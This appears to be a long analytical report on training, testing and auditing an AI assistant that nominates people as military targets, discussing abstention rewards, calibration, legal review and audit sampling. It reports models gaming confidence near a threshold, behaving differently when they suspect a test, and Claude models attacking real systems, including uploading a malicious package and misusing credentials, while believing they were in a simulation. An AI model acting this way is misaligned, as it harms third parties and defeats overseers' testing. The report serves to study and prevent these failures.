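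Developers can also make synthetic cases by taking a file about someone whose status is established and removing the record that settled it. For the van driver, they could delete the recording of his voice. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did something similar with HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two particular paragraphs to answer. They removed neither, one or both of these paragraphs but always supplied eight in total, so a model couldn't tell from the number whether any had been removed. In other files, developers should delete a record that doesn't help establish the person's status and keep the original label. Otherwise the model may learn to answer "cannot be determined" whenever a record is missing.

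Labelling these files takes both an analyst who knows the district and a legal adviser. The analyst can judge whether a new phone and a late-night trip have an ordinary explanation there, and the adviser can judge whether the facts, if true, would make the driver a lawful target. An analyst working alone might label him a fighter for moving ammunition between two distant warehouses, which would be wrong under the ICRC's test. If two analysts disagree about what the records show, "cannot be determined" is probably the right label. If two lawyers disagree about the definition, the file should stay out of the training data until the ministry settles it. Nobody should label files they nominated.

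*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that examples of abstaining can help a model abstain when it should, if developers use them carefully. Damani and colleagues' results suggest why care is needed. Before the main training on maths problems, they gave one model 500 examples of how to reason about its own uncertainty. Its confidence became more accurate, but it answered 44 per cent of questions on unfamiliar subjects correctly, compared with 51 per cent for a model without the examples.

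### A reward that makes guessing unprofitable

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If only right answers earn points, a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) found that such a reward quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose scoring tests in a way that makes guessing costly, and developers can use the same rule as a training reward. Let t be the confidence required before answering. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

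q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model is more likely to be right than the threshold requires. With t at 95 per cent, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.95/0.05, or 19. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but their formula gives 3.)

| Probability that the label is right | Expected reward with no penalty | Expected reward with a penalty of 19 |
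|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −5.00 |

The penalty of 19 equals the ratio of harms that gives a 95 per cent nomination threshold, so developers can take it directly from the ministry's decision. But the reward also deducts 19 points for a wrong "civilian" label, which creates a loophole. In the invented city where 3 per cent of adults are fighters, a model that labels everybody "civilian" scores an average of 0.40 points per file (0.97 − 0.03 × 19) without using any evidence.

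Training on equal numbers of fighters and civilians closes the loophole but makes the model's probabilities too high for a population with few fighters. If the model correctly gives a training file a 95 per cent chance of belonging to a fighter, the odds are 19 to 1. In the city, the odds before considering the evidence are 3 to 97 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives a probability of only about 37 per cent. Developers have to correct the model's figure for this difference before anyone compares it with the threshold.

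### Can one model follow different thresholds?

A ministry may change the threshold, and retraining the assistant each time would be slow. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target its prompt stated. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions from mathematics and HotpotQA, and tested it on eight sets of maths, science and factual questions. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the model abstained more often, on about 49 per cent of questions instead of 19. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, which was still about 9 points short of the 90 per cent target.

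A larger model trained in the same way met every target on school maths problems, but on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts. The van driver's file has the same problem, because reasoning can't reveal who has his phone now.

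Other researchers had earlier failed to make a model respond to different targets, and He and colleagues trace this failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. It then divides the differences by the spread of the scores. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels out the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so a penalty of 19 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

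He and colleagues removed the division, but large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets during training. At a target of 95 per cent, for example, dividing every reward by 20 gives 0.05 for a right answer and −0.95 for a wrong one, and answering still has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 95 per cent. They trained only on targets up to 90 per cent, but on competition maths the model still responded sensibly to targets up to 95 per cent.

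### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can instead have the model always give an answer and a confidence level, and apply the threshold afterwards. Damani and colleagues' reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. An answer of "fighter, 70 per cent" scores 0.91 if right and −0.49 if wrong. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right.

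This reward is closely related to the penalty for guessing. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging the penalty rule over all possible thresholds, which in effect trains the model for all of them at once, gives a reward much like the Brier score.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA, the expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy stayed about the same (63 and 62 per cent). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still far too large for a threshold of 95 per cent.

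Rounding can also affect whom the assistant nominates. A model that He and colleagues trained with this reward stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. With a threshold of 95 per cent, an assistant that rounded this way could nominate only people for whom it stated 100 per cent confidence.

All these experiments used questions with known answers. Their error rates may not carry over to intelligence data, because a real person's status may never become known and fighters change their behaviour to avoid detection. The reward also depends on correct labels. If the labels count police officers as fighters, a model can learn the same error and still appear perfectly calibrated.

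### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about events after the model's training, and some lack necessary information, including maths and science problems from which Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the background. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

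Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were built from and found that the extra training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason made its answers more accurate, but it abstained no more reliably and sometimes less. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Some answers relied on facts that the model had invented to replace missing information.

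*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. This suggests that software could also search a targeting assistant's written reasoning for doubt and hold the nomination if it finds any. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt in the reasoning as abstention, they also got more false alarms, but an unnecessary question to an analyst does much less harm than a wrong nomination.

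The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores don't describe current models. Training methods have improved too. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining based on the model's several attempts at the same question. This method beat training with fixed rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on 17 of 31 test sets, without losing accuracy.

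### Principles the model can reason from

Developers can't write an example for every situation, so some also train models on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and judgement that Anthropic wants its models to have. OpenAI has a comparable public document, the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

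Anthropic's constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but it says that clear rules make most sense when errors are very costly, when judgement may be unreliable, or when people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. All three conditions apply to nominating people as targets. The constitution's warning against being helpful only in a "refuse-if-in-doubt way" is sensible for a general assistant, but a targeting assistant should refuse or defer a nomination when doubt remains above the permitted level. Askell and colleagues say that they wrote the document for general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a force would need to write its own principles for nominations.

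Proposals for law-following AI concern what a model should do when its user wants something illegal. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. They draw on the law of agency, under which a human agent must obey the law even when acting for someone else.

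Legal language can't always be used directly in training. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws rely on human concepts, such as intent, that are hard to apply to AI. An instruction to nominate someone only with an "honest belief" has this problem. A principle that refers to the file is easier to follow and check: "Do not nominate a man unless at least one record shows something he did himself."

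Some evidence suggests that explaining principles works better than showing correct behaviour alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

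Kutasov and colleagues then tried a different kind of example, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. A set of these examples worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. Developers of a targeting assistant could write similar conversations. An analyst might ask what to do after a superior tells him to leave out a neighbour's remark that the driver sold his phone. The model would explain that someone else may therefore have made the call, so the analyst should keep the remark in the file and find out who has the phone.

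These results are about misconduct, and they don't show that principles make a model's probability estimates more accurate. A model could refuse every unlawful order and still be 97 per cent confident in its classification of the driver when the evidence supports only 70 per cent.

### How the training can fail

A model can learn to abstain on everything. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, measured across 500 easy questions, fell from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94 per cent of the time. Training on the hard questions had made the model abstain in general. When the researchers removed the hard questions' influence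 on the reward, the model kept answering the easy ones.

Developers can easily miss that a model has learned to abstain on every file, because its average reward rises. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 19, a model that is right about 80 per cent of files averages −3 points by answering them all and 0 by abstaining on them all. Developers should therefore track how many easy files the model still answers, and regularly force it to answer some of those it declines to check whether it still can. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training, before the model has found many correct answers. Che and colleagues address the problem by requiring an answer and a confidence level during training and applying the threshold for abstaining outside the model. In a single run with a larger model, this method produced answers to 98 per cent of questions, and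 94 per cent of those answers were correct.

A model can also learn to state a convenient confidence just above the threshold. This may happen if developers reward it for nominations that operators approve, because a score of 96 per cent gets a file onto the list and 94 per cent doesn't. If it has happened, scores will cluster at 96 and 97 per cent, few will fall just below 95, and well over 4 per cent of the nominations in the cluster will be wrong. Che and colleagues produced a related failure in simulations. When the model got no feedback on confidence levels below the threshold, its stated confidence drifted onto the threshold.

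The reward should therefore depend on accuracy at every confidence level. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that a model can't game a reward built from the penalty rule in this way if the reward gives some weight to every threshold. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards confidence on the correct side of a threshold, with a larger reward the further the confidence is from the threshold. It trains with several thresholds so that the model doesn't adapt to just one.

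Pressure from a superior may produce the same inflated number. Suppose the assistant gives the driver 70 per cent, then a colonel writes that headquarters needs him on the list by noon, and the assistant raises its figure to 96. The colonel's rank and deadline are not evidence about the driver. Developers can test for this by running the same file with and without the message, and can train on such pairs with the same correct response for both. They also need pairs in which the superior supplies real evidence, or the model may learn to ignore everything a colonel writes. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law even when told to break it. An inflated probability is harder to detect than an openly illegal act, because a reviewer sees only a plausible number.

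Other models may learn surface cues. If the people who write the doubtful examples often use the word "civilian", a model may abstain whenever the word appears and be overconfident when it doesn't. It might then defer a clear case because a report contains the phrase "no civilians nearby", and nominate the van driver because he appears in his file only as "the subject". To detect this, developers can reword a file without changing the facts, then change one decisive fact and leave the rest of the wording alone. Only the second change should affect the response.

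Later training can undo what the model has learned. In the Tülu 3 models, a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reduced abstention. But Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, so the loss isn't inevitable and probably depends on what the later training rewards. A routine update that teaches the assistant to summarise reports more decisively could unintentionally make it less willing to say "cannot be determined". When a force tests each new version on old files, it should therefore include doubtful cases. People with access to a model can also deliberately train it to stop refusing.

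### A learned disposition and a fixed rule

A small program outside the model can enforce some limits without any training. It can reject a nomination if the probability is below 95 per cent, a record has expired, or the field for evidence about the individual is empty. If the program works correctly and every nomination has to pass through it, none that breaks these rules will get through. This remains true when the model is updated, and the ministry can change the threshold without retraining the model.

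Like the ethical governor, the program can't guarantee that its inputs are true, so a nomination with an inflated probability passes. It also can't detect a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a spreadsheet of exam candidates attached as evidence of membership in an armed group.

A trained model might detect the spreadsheet, but training can't guarantee that it will. The proof that answering increases expected reward only above the threshold assumes a model that estimates its chance of being right accurately and always maximises its reward. He and colleagues state that the proof describes ideal behaviour, not what a trained model will do. Developers can measure how often a model abstains when it should, but that rate applies only to files like the ones they tested.

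An assistant should therefore nominate someone only if the model finds no unresolved reason to defer or refuse and the outside program finds no broken rule. This will delay some correct nominations. It also means that a colonel who persuades the model to raise its estimate to 96 per cent still can't get the driver onto the list if the record of the driver's phone has expired.

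## Testing the assistant before it is used

The model's training and the program that enforces fixed rules could each fail on a file like the van driver's, so a force has to test both before relying on them. Testers can give the assistant files for which analysts and legal advisers have already agreed on the right response under the procedure proposed earlier. Pairs of files that differ in one fact are especially useful because they show how that fact affects the response.

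### Building the test files

Some pairs of test files differ in a fact that determines whether the person may lawfully be attacked. For example, one file describes a fighter on a roof aiming a rifle at a patrol, and the other describes the same man on the same roof with the rifle at his feet and his hands up. The assistant may nominate him as a target in the first case, but in the second it must refuse and tell the operator and the commander at once. Testers should give credit only when both responses are right, because otherwise an assistant that refused everything would earn half the marks.

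Changing whether the man in a test file is armed takes more care. A legal adviser may conclude that a man holding a rifle at a firing position is participating directly in hostilities, but that there is too much doubt to attack the same man if he is holding a shovel. In a district where farmers carry rifles to guard their animals, however, the right response to an armed man on a track may be to defer. The adviser therefore has to write the expected response for each file separately.

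In other pairs, the changed fact should make no difference. Testers can replace a name typical of one ethnic group with a name typical of another and change nothing else. Changing the district is harder, because fighters may be more common in one district than in another, which can legitimately shift the probability a little. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing two districts where fighters are about equally common.

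A language model may respond differently to the same file on two runs, so testers need to know how often this happens by chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 1,000 files get a different response when they are run again unchanged. If the number is still 30 when testers change only the person's ethnicity, chance could explain the differences. If it rises to 90, and 80 of those switches are towards nominating members of the same ethnic group as targets, the assistant is treating ethnicity as evidence.

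A third kind of test removes evidence until the right response changes from nominating to deferring. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with whole battles in *WARBENCH*. They turned 136 engagements since 1945 into anonymous scenarios, asked nine language models for a plan, and then deleted between 20 and 80 per cent of the sentences. The tactical quality of Claude Opus 4.6's plans, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 with full information to 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Replacing 40 per cent of the information with contradictory reports lowered the score further than deleting it, to 0.48.

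The models didn't consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. They often relied on whatever information was left, such as troop numbers, and when two reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. The test partly encouraged this behaviour, because the sample prompt told the model to draft a detailed course of action, and the scoring gave points for targets, forces, timing and protecting one's own troops, but none for asking a question. A force that wants its assistant to defer has to score a well-founded deferral as a correct answer.

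The last group of files puts the assistant under pressure. A single message from a colonel who wants the driver on the list by noon is a fairly mild test. *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns that an assistant that refuses a single prompt may not keep refusing over a longer exchange. Testers can have the colonel write five times, more insistently each time, without adding any fact about the driver.

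The model can also comply with the law less often if a force cuts short its reasoning to save time or compresses it to run on a laptop near the front. Reasoning before answering raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points in the five *WARBENCH* models that could do it. Compression had a far larger effect. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, complied in 31 per cent of the legal tests at its normal precision of 16 bits per number, but in only 7.5 per cent at 4 bits. A force therefore needs to test the exact version it will use, with the same hardware and time limits.

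### What to report

The table compares the expected responses to 300 test files with the responses an assistant gave. All the numbers are invented.

| Expected response | Nominated with a flag | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nominate with a flag | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Defer | 6 | 84 | 10 |
| Refuse | 2 | 18 | 80 |

The assistant matched the expected response in 234 of 300 files, or 78 per cent. In 58 of its 66 mistakes, it was too cautious or sent an analyst a pointless question. In the other eight, it made a nomination it should not have made. Another assistant that matched 270 files but made 20 such nominations would score higher overall but be more dangerous, so testers should publish the whole table of results.

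Testers should also check the wording of each response. FitzGerald and colleagues found that some models deflected up to 21.3 per cent of soldiers' questions, in addition to those they refused outright. Such a vague answer does not count as a deferral under the procedure, which requires a specific question to a named person.

Testers have to recalculate the wrong-nomination rate for the population the force will search, because fighters usually make up a far larger share of a test set than of a city. Their report should state the base rate they assumed.

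The force can use the share of cases deferred to work out how many analysts it needs. Testers have to report calibration by group, because errors can cancel out in the average. Suppose the assistant gives each of 1,000 people a 95 per cent probability of being a fighter, and 950 of them are fighters. Its calibration is perfect on average. But if 873 of the 900 long-term residents (97 per cent) are fighters and only 77 of the 100 displaced people are, the assistant slightly understates the probability for residents and badly overstates it for displaced people.

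A small test can also miss rare errors. If an assistant handles 300 surrender files without a mistake, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 1 per cent of such cases. Even that figure holds only if real surrenders resemble the ones in the files.

### A test of what models choose to attack

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested which targets language models choose in a simulated air conflict. He ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, one model played six unnamed countries over 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. Another component summarised the results for the next turn. Half of the actions on the menu were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and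 five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | two-thirds | about a third | one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 choices, so even Llama chose a civilian target less than 2 per cent of the time. That is still alarming, because the menu labelled the targets plainly. Only the difference between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant. The models hardly differed in how often they struck dual-use targets, which may be lawful to attack.

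To compare the harm, Drinkall gave each strike on a dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. The figures ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a test ending after one answer would have missed. The trend held for all three models.

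The study's scenarios differed only in whether they were set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, so they also test whether an irrelevant fact affects a model's choice of strikes. The region had no significant effect on civilian strikes, but Gemini chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea.

Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since about half the options were strikes, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The models are also well behind current ones. For a targeting assistant, the more important limitation is that the study doesn't test how a model judges a person's status. The menu states what every target is, and none of the targets is an individual. A model that never selects "civilian hospital" has shown that it won't choose to bomb something labelled a hospital, but it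 may still nominate the van driver because his file has no such label.

### Do models refuse unlawful requests?

In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 openly unlawful prompts based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8 per cent (Mistral Large) to 100 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). When given a standing instruction that listed prohibited acts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained its refusal of 98 per cent of the unlawful prompts, up from 25 per cent without the instruction. It also answered more of the lawful prompts, 94 per cent instead of 66 per cent.

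The models did worse when technical language surrounded the unlawful request. One prompt was a request for a drone program that would find hospitals and launch missiles at them. Some models supplied part of the code even though their replies included an objection.

Later studies suggest that this result overstates how well models comply with the law, though they used different tasks and so don't directly replicate it. In *WARBENCH*, models had to notice legal problems in a tactical scenario. Compliance ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, and most violations occurred because a model failed to recognise that a legal limit applied. Refusal rates were a poor guide to compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the scenarios, compared with Claude's 8 per cent, but its compliance was lower, at 88.5 per cent. The three closed commercial models also refused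 scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the post-Soviet region, where Li and colleagues describe the violence as comparable.

The three language models that marked the answers were among the nine tested, which could have biased the scores. Li and colleagues limited this risk by having military lawyers write checklists for the markers. In a trial on 27 scenarios, five models agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time with the checklists and 71 per cent without them. A force that uses AI to mark its tests should also have military lawyers write checklists, and should have people re-mark a sample of the answers.

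*ARMOR 2025* (2026) asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, based on US doctrine. The models answered between 81 and 95 per cent correctly. The benchmark counts every refusal as a failure because its questions are legitimate, and some models apparently refused them because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Mavi and colleagues count refusals as successes because their questions are unlawful. A targeting assistant will receive both kinds of question, so it needs a test that mixes them. A model could also answer all 519 questions correctly and yet confuse two men with the same name.

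### Legal review before adoption

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when the state studies or develops it. Buchan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) that this is one of the few rules of the law of armed conflict that apply in peacetime. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) points out that states don't have to share their reviews. Outsiders may therefore never learn whether a state has reviewed its targeting assistant.

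It is disputed whether Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review a targeting assistant before using it. The ICRC (2026) classifies autonomous weapon systems as weapons, so Article 36 clearly applies to them. But a targeting assistant doesn't fire anything. On a narrow reading, it is closer to a map or a radar screen, and the state only has to review the missile.

The treaty doesn't define "weapon, means or method of warfare", so the phrase can be read more broadly. A blog post published by the ICRC (2022) argues that states should review "technologies of warfare", because technology that isn't a weapon may affect what a military can do as much as a weapon does. The word "method" gives this view some support. A force that starts choosing whom to attack by scoring phone records has arguably changed how it fights, even if it uses the same missiles. Critics can reply that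 forces also plan attacks with spreadsheets and telephones, and nobody reviews those. A reasonable rule would be to review software that classifies people or objects as possible targets.

A state that accepts the broad reading has to repeat the review, because an assistant's error rate changes with each new version, threshold or population, whereas a rifle stays much the same. Each review should state the conditions it covers, and its approval should lapse when they change. A state that prefers the narrow reading still needs the same tests, because its commanders can't take feasible precautions against errors that nobody has measured.

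The state should also write some of the tests itself. Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn in *Collaboration without over reliance* that the push to make military AI "lawful by design" may lead states to rely too much on industry. A supplier that has seen the test files can train its model to pass the tests, deliberately or not.

### When a model suspects a test

Secret test files are of limited use if the model can recognise them as a test. *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit before deployment. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test.

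A model might be more careful when it suspects it is being tested, so it could defer on the driver's file during a test but nominate him in the war. Invented files are more likely to raise suspicion because they tend to be short and tidy, with one conspicuous odd fact. Old intelligence files, with their duplicates and misspelt names, are harder to recognise as tests, and investigators have since established the correct answers for some of them. Using old files doesn't rule out the problem, so the force also needs checks on live cases.

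### When a model mistakes reality for a test

The opposite mistake has already happened in cybersecurity. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. It disclosed a fourth in September. In each case, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but someone had configured the test wrongly and the model was online.

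In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. When investigators reran the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

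Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it was allowed to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic had not found signs of behaviour this severe in its tests before release. None of its cybersecurity exercises had included both mixed signs of whether the environment was real and a task with no permitted solution. In a later reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models' severely harmful actions always followed a statement that the environment was simulated. This was true of the reconstruction, so the result is hard to interpret. One kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning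 would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

None of these incidents involved military targeting, so applying them to a targeting assistant is an inference. Armed forces use the same software in exercises and in war. A real file might contain an exercise code name that somebody forgot to delete, or arrive the day after a week of drills. If the assistant concluded from this that nobody could be hurt, it might nominate the driver without mentioning that his phone had changed hands. The operator would see an ordinary nomination, with nothing to reveal the mistake unless the software displayed the model's reasoning.

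The safest rule is for the assistant to treat every file as real. The software that passes nominations to the strike planners should keep exercises separate, so that safety never depends on the model correctly detecting an exercise. Testers can check whether the assistant follows the rule by using one more kind of pair, in which the same file appears with and without signs of an exercise. The assistant should give the same response to both versions.

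The tests should also include a task with no permitted solution, since the models in Anthropic's incidents kept looking for a way to complete their tasks. For example, an officer could ask for ten names from 200 files, none of which contains enough evidence for a nomination. The assistant passes if it nominates nobody.

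## Auditing the system in use

An assistant that passes every test can still go wrong in use, because new versions arrive, civilians change their habits and reviewers get tired. A force will notice these failures only if it logs how the assistant and its reviewers handle each person and regularly checks a sample of the cases. It also has to find out whether the people in the sample were lawful targets, which is often very hard after they have been killed.

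### What to log

The log needs an entry for everyone the assistant assesses, including people it does not nominate.

| Log entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A copy of the records used, with their dates | What evidence was available at the time, and had any of it expired? |
| The version of the model | Did the errors start with an update? |
| The probability | Are people at 95 per cent lawful targets 95 times in 100? |
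| The threshold in force, and the order that set it | Would the assistant have nominated this person last week? |
| The assistant's response, with its reasons | Should it have deferred or refused instead? |
| The reviewer | Do some reviewers approve far more nominations than others? |
| The time spent and the records opened | Did the reviewer have a real chance of finding a mistake? |
| The decision, with the reviewer's reasons | Did the reviewer have any evidence besides the assistant's? |
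| The outcome, with the source for it | What happened to the person, and who established their status? |

Suppose the force kills the van driver, and two years later his family asks why. An investigator might find in the log that the assistant gave him 96 per cent, that somebody had lowered the threshold from 97 to 95 the day before, and that the reviewer spent 40 seconds on the file without playing the recording of the call. The current file would contain none of this, and might include a newer note describing him as a dead member of the group.

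In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes military AI as a chain of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. The log should therefore record the output of every program in the chain. Otherwise an auditor may see that a nomination was wrong but not whether the error came from the translation, the classification or the phone tracking.

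The unit that uses the assistant should not be able to edit or delete the log. Records are also easy to lose without tampering. When Airwars asked US Central Command for its data on recognised civilian harm, the command replied that the information was not immediately on hand because it covered several campaigns over 18 to 20 years. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has scrapped a records database.

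### Sampling the cases

Auditors can't investigate everyone thoroughly, so they need a random sample. If the true wrong-nomination rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen nominations include no wrong one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 per cent and 300 cases, that chance is about 5 per cent. So 300 cases without an error, as in the test with surrender files, show only that the rate is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that it is below 0.5 per cent, auditors need about 600 cases without an error. One error in 300 cases raises the upper limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

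If the assistant gives 300 nominated people an average probability of 97 per cent of being lawful targets, auditors should expect about nine of them not to be. If they find 24, the true error rate is probably between 5 and 12 per cent, not 3 per cent. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference, so the assistant is overconfident.

A sample that is large enough overall may include too few people from a small group to estimate the error rate for that group. If displaced people make up 5 per cent of the nominations, a sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them. Finding no errors among those 15 would be compatible with a wrong-nomination rate of up to 18 per cent, so auditors have to draw a separate, larger sample from such groups. They also have to repeat the sampling after an update to the system.

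The audit sample must include people the assistant deferred or refused to nominate, because checking nominations alone cannot reveal the fighters it missed. In a hypothetical month, the assistant assesses 10,000 people, nominates 400, defers 600 and refuses 9,000. If auditors check 300 of the refusals and find six fighters, the assistant has probably missed about 180 fighters among all the refusals.

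Auditing deferred cases also helps to protect civilians. Suppose the assistant gave 300 deferred people an average probability of 70 per cent of being fighters, but only 120 of them (40 per cent) prove to be fighters. Its estimates are far too high in this range and may also be too high above the threshold. Investigators have a better chance of establishing the status of deferred people because they are usually still alive.

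The sample should also include nominations that a reviewer rejected. If 90 per cent of the approved people and 90 per cent of the rejected ones turn out to be lawful targets, the reviewers did no better than chance at telling lawful targets from other people.

These checks intrude on the lives of people who are mostly civilians. Auditors should use records the force already holds where they can, and an audit should never put anyone on the target list directly.

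### Planting test cases

Auditors can test reviewers more easily than they can test the assistant, because they can plant cases whose answers they already know. For example, they might mix 40 wrong nominations into a month's work, each containing a mistake that a careful reviewer could find. If the reviewers reject 22, auditors can estimate that they catch about 55 per cent of such errors, though with so few cases the true figure could be between about 40 and 70 per cent. Auditors also have to plant sound nominations to detect reviewers who reject everything.

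The planted mistakes should resemble the ones that occur in real files, such as mistranslating a word or confusing two men with the same name. If every planted mistake is a wrong date, the reviewers will soon learn to look at the dates.

The people in planted files must be fictitious, and software must remove any planted file that a reviewer approves before it reaches anyone who plans strikes. If the software failed and the file contained a real address, a strike could kill the people who live there. Reviewers should know that some files are planted, but they must treat every file as real.

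### When nobody knows who the dead person was

The sampling calculations assume that auditors can tell a correct nomination from a wrong one. This can be difficult after a fatal strike, because the person killed can't be questioned and the force that killed him usually judges his status, often without access to the place where he died. That force also has reasons to conclude that it was right, including protecting its reputation and avoiding compensation claims.

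In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that an airstrike near the Somali town of El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, as The Intercept (2019) reported. An audit that took its outcomes from the first announcement would have counted all five deaths as correct. Developers who used those outcomes as training labels would have taught the model the same mistake.

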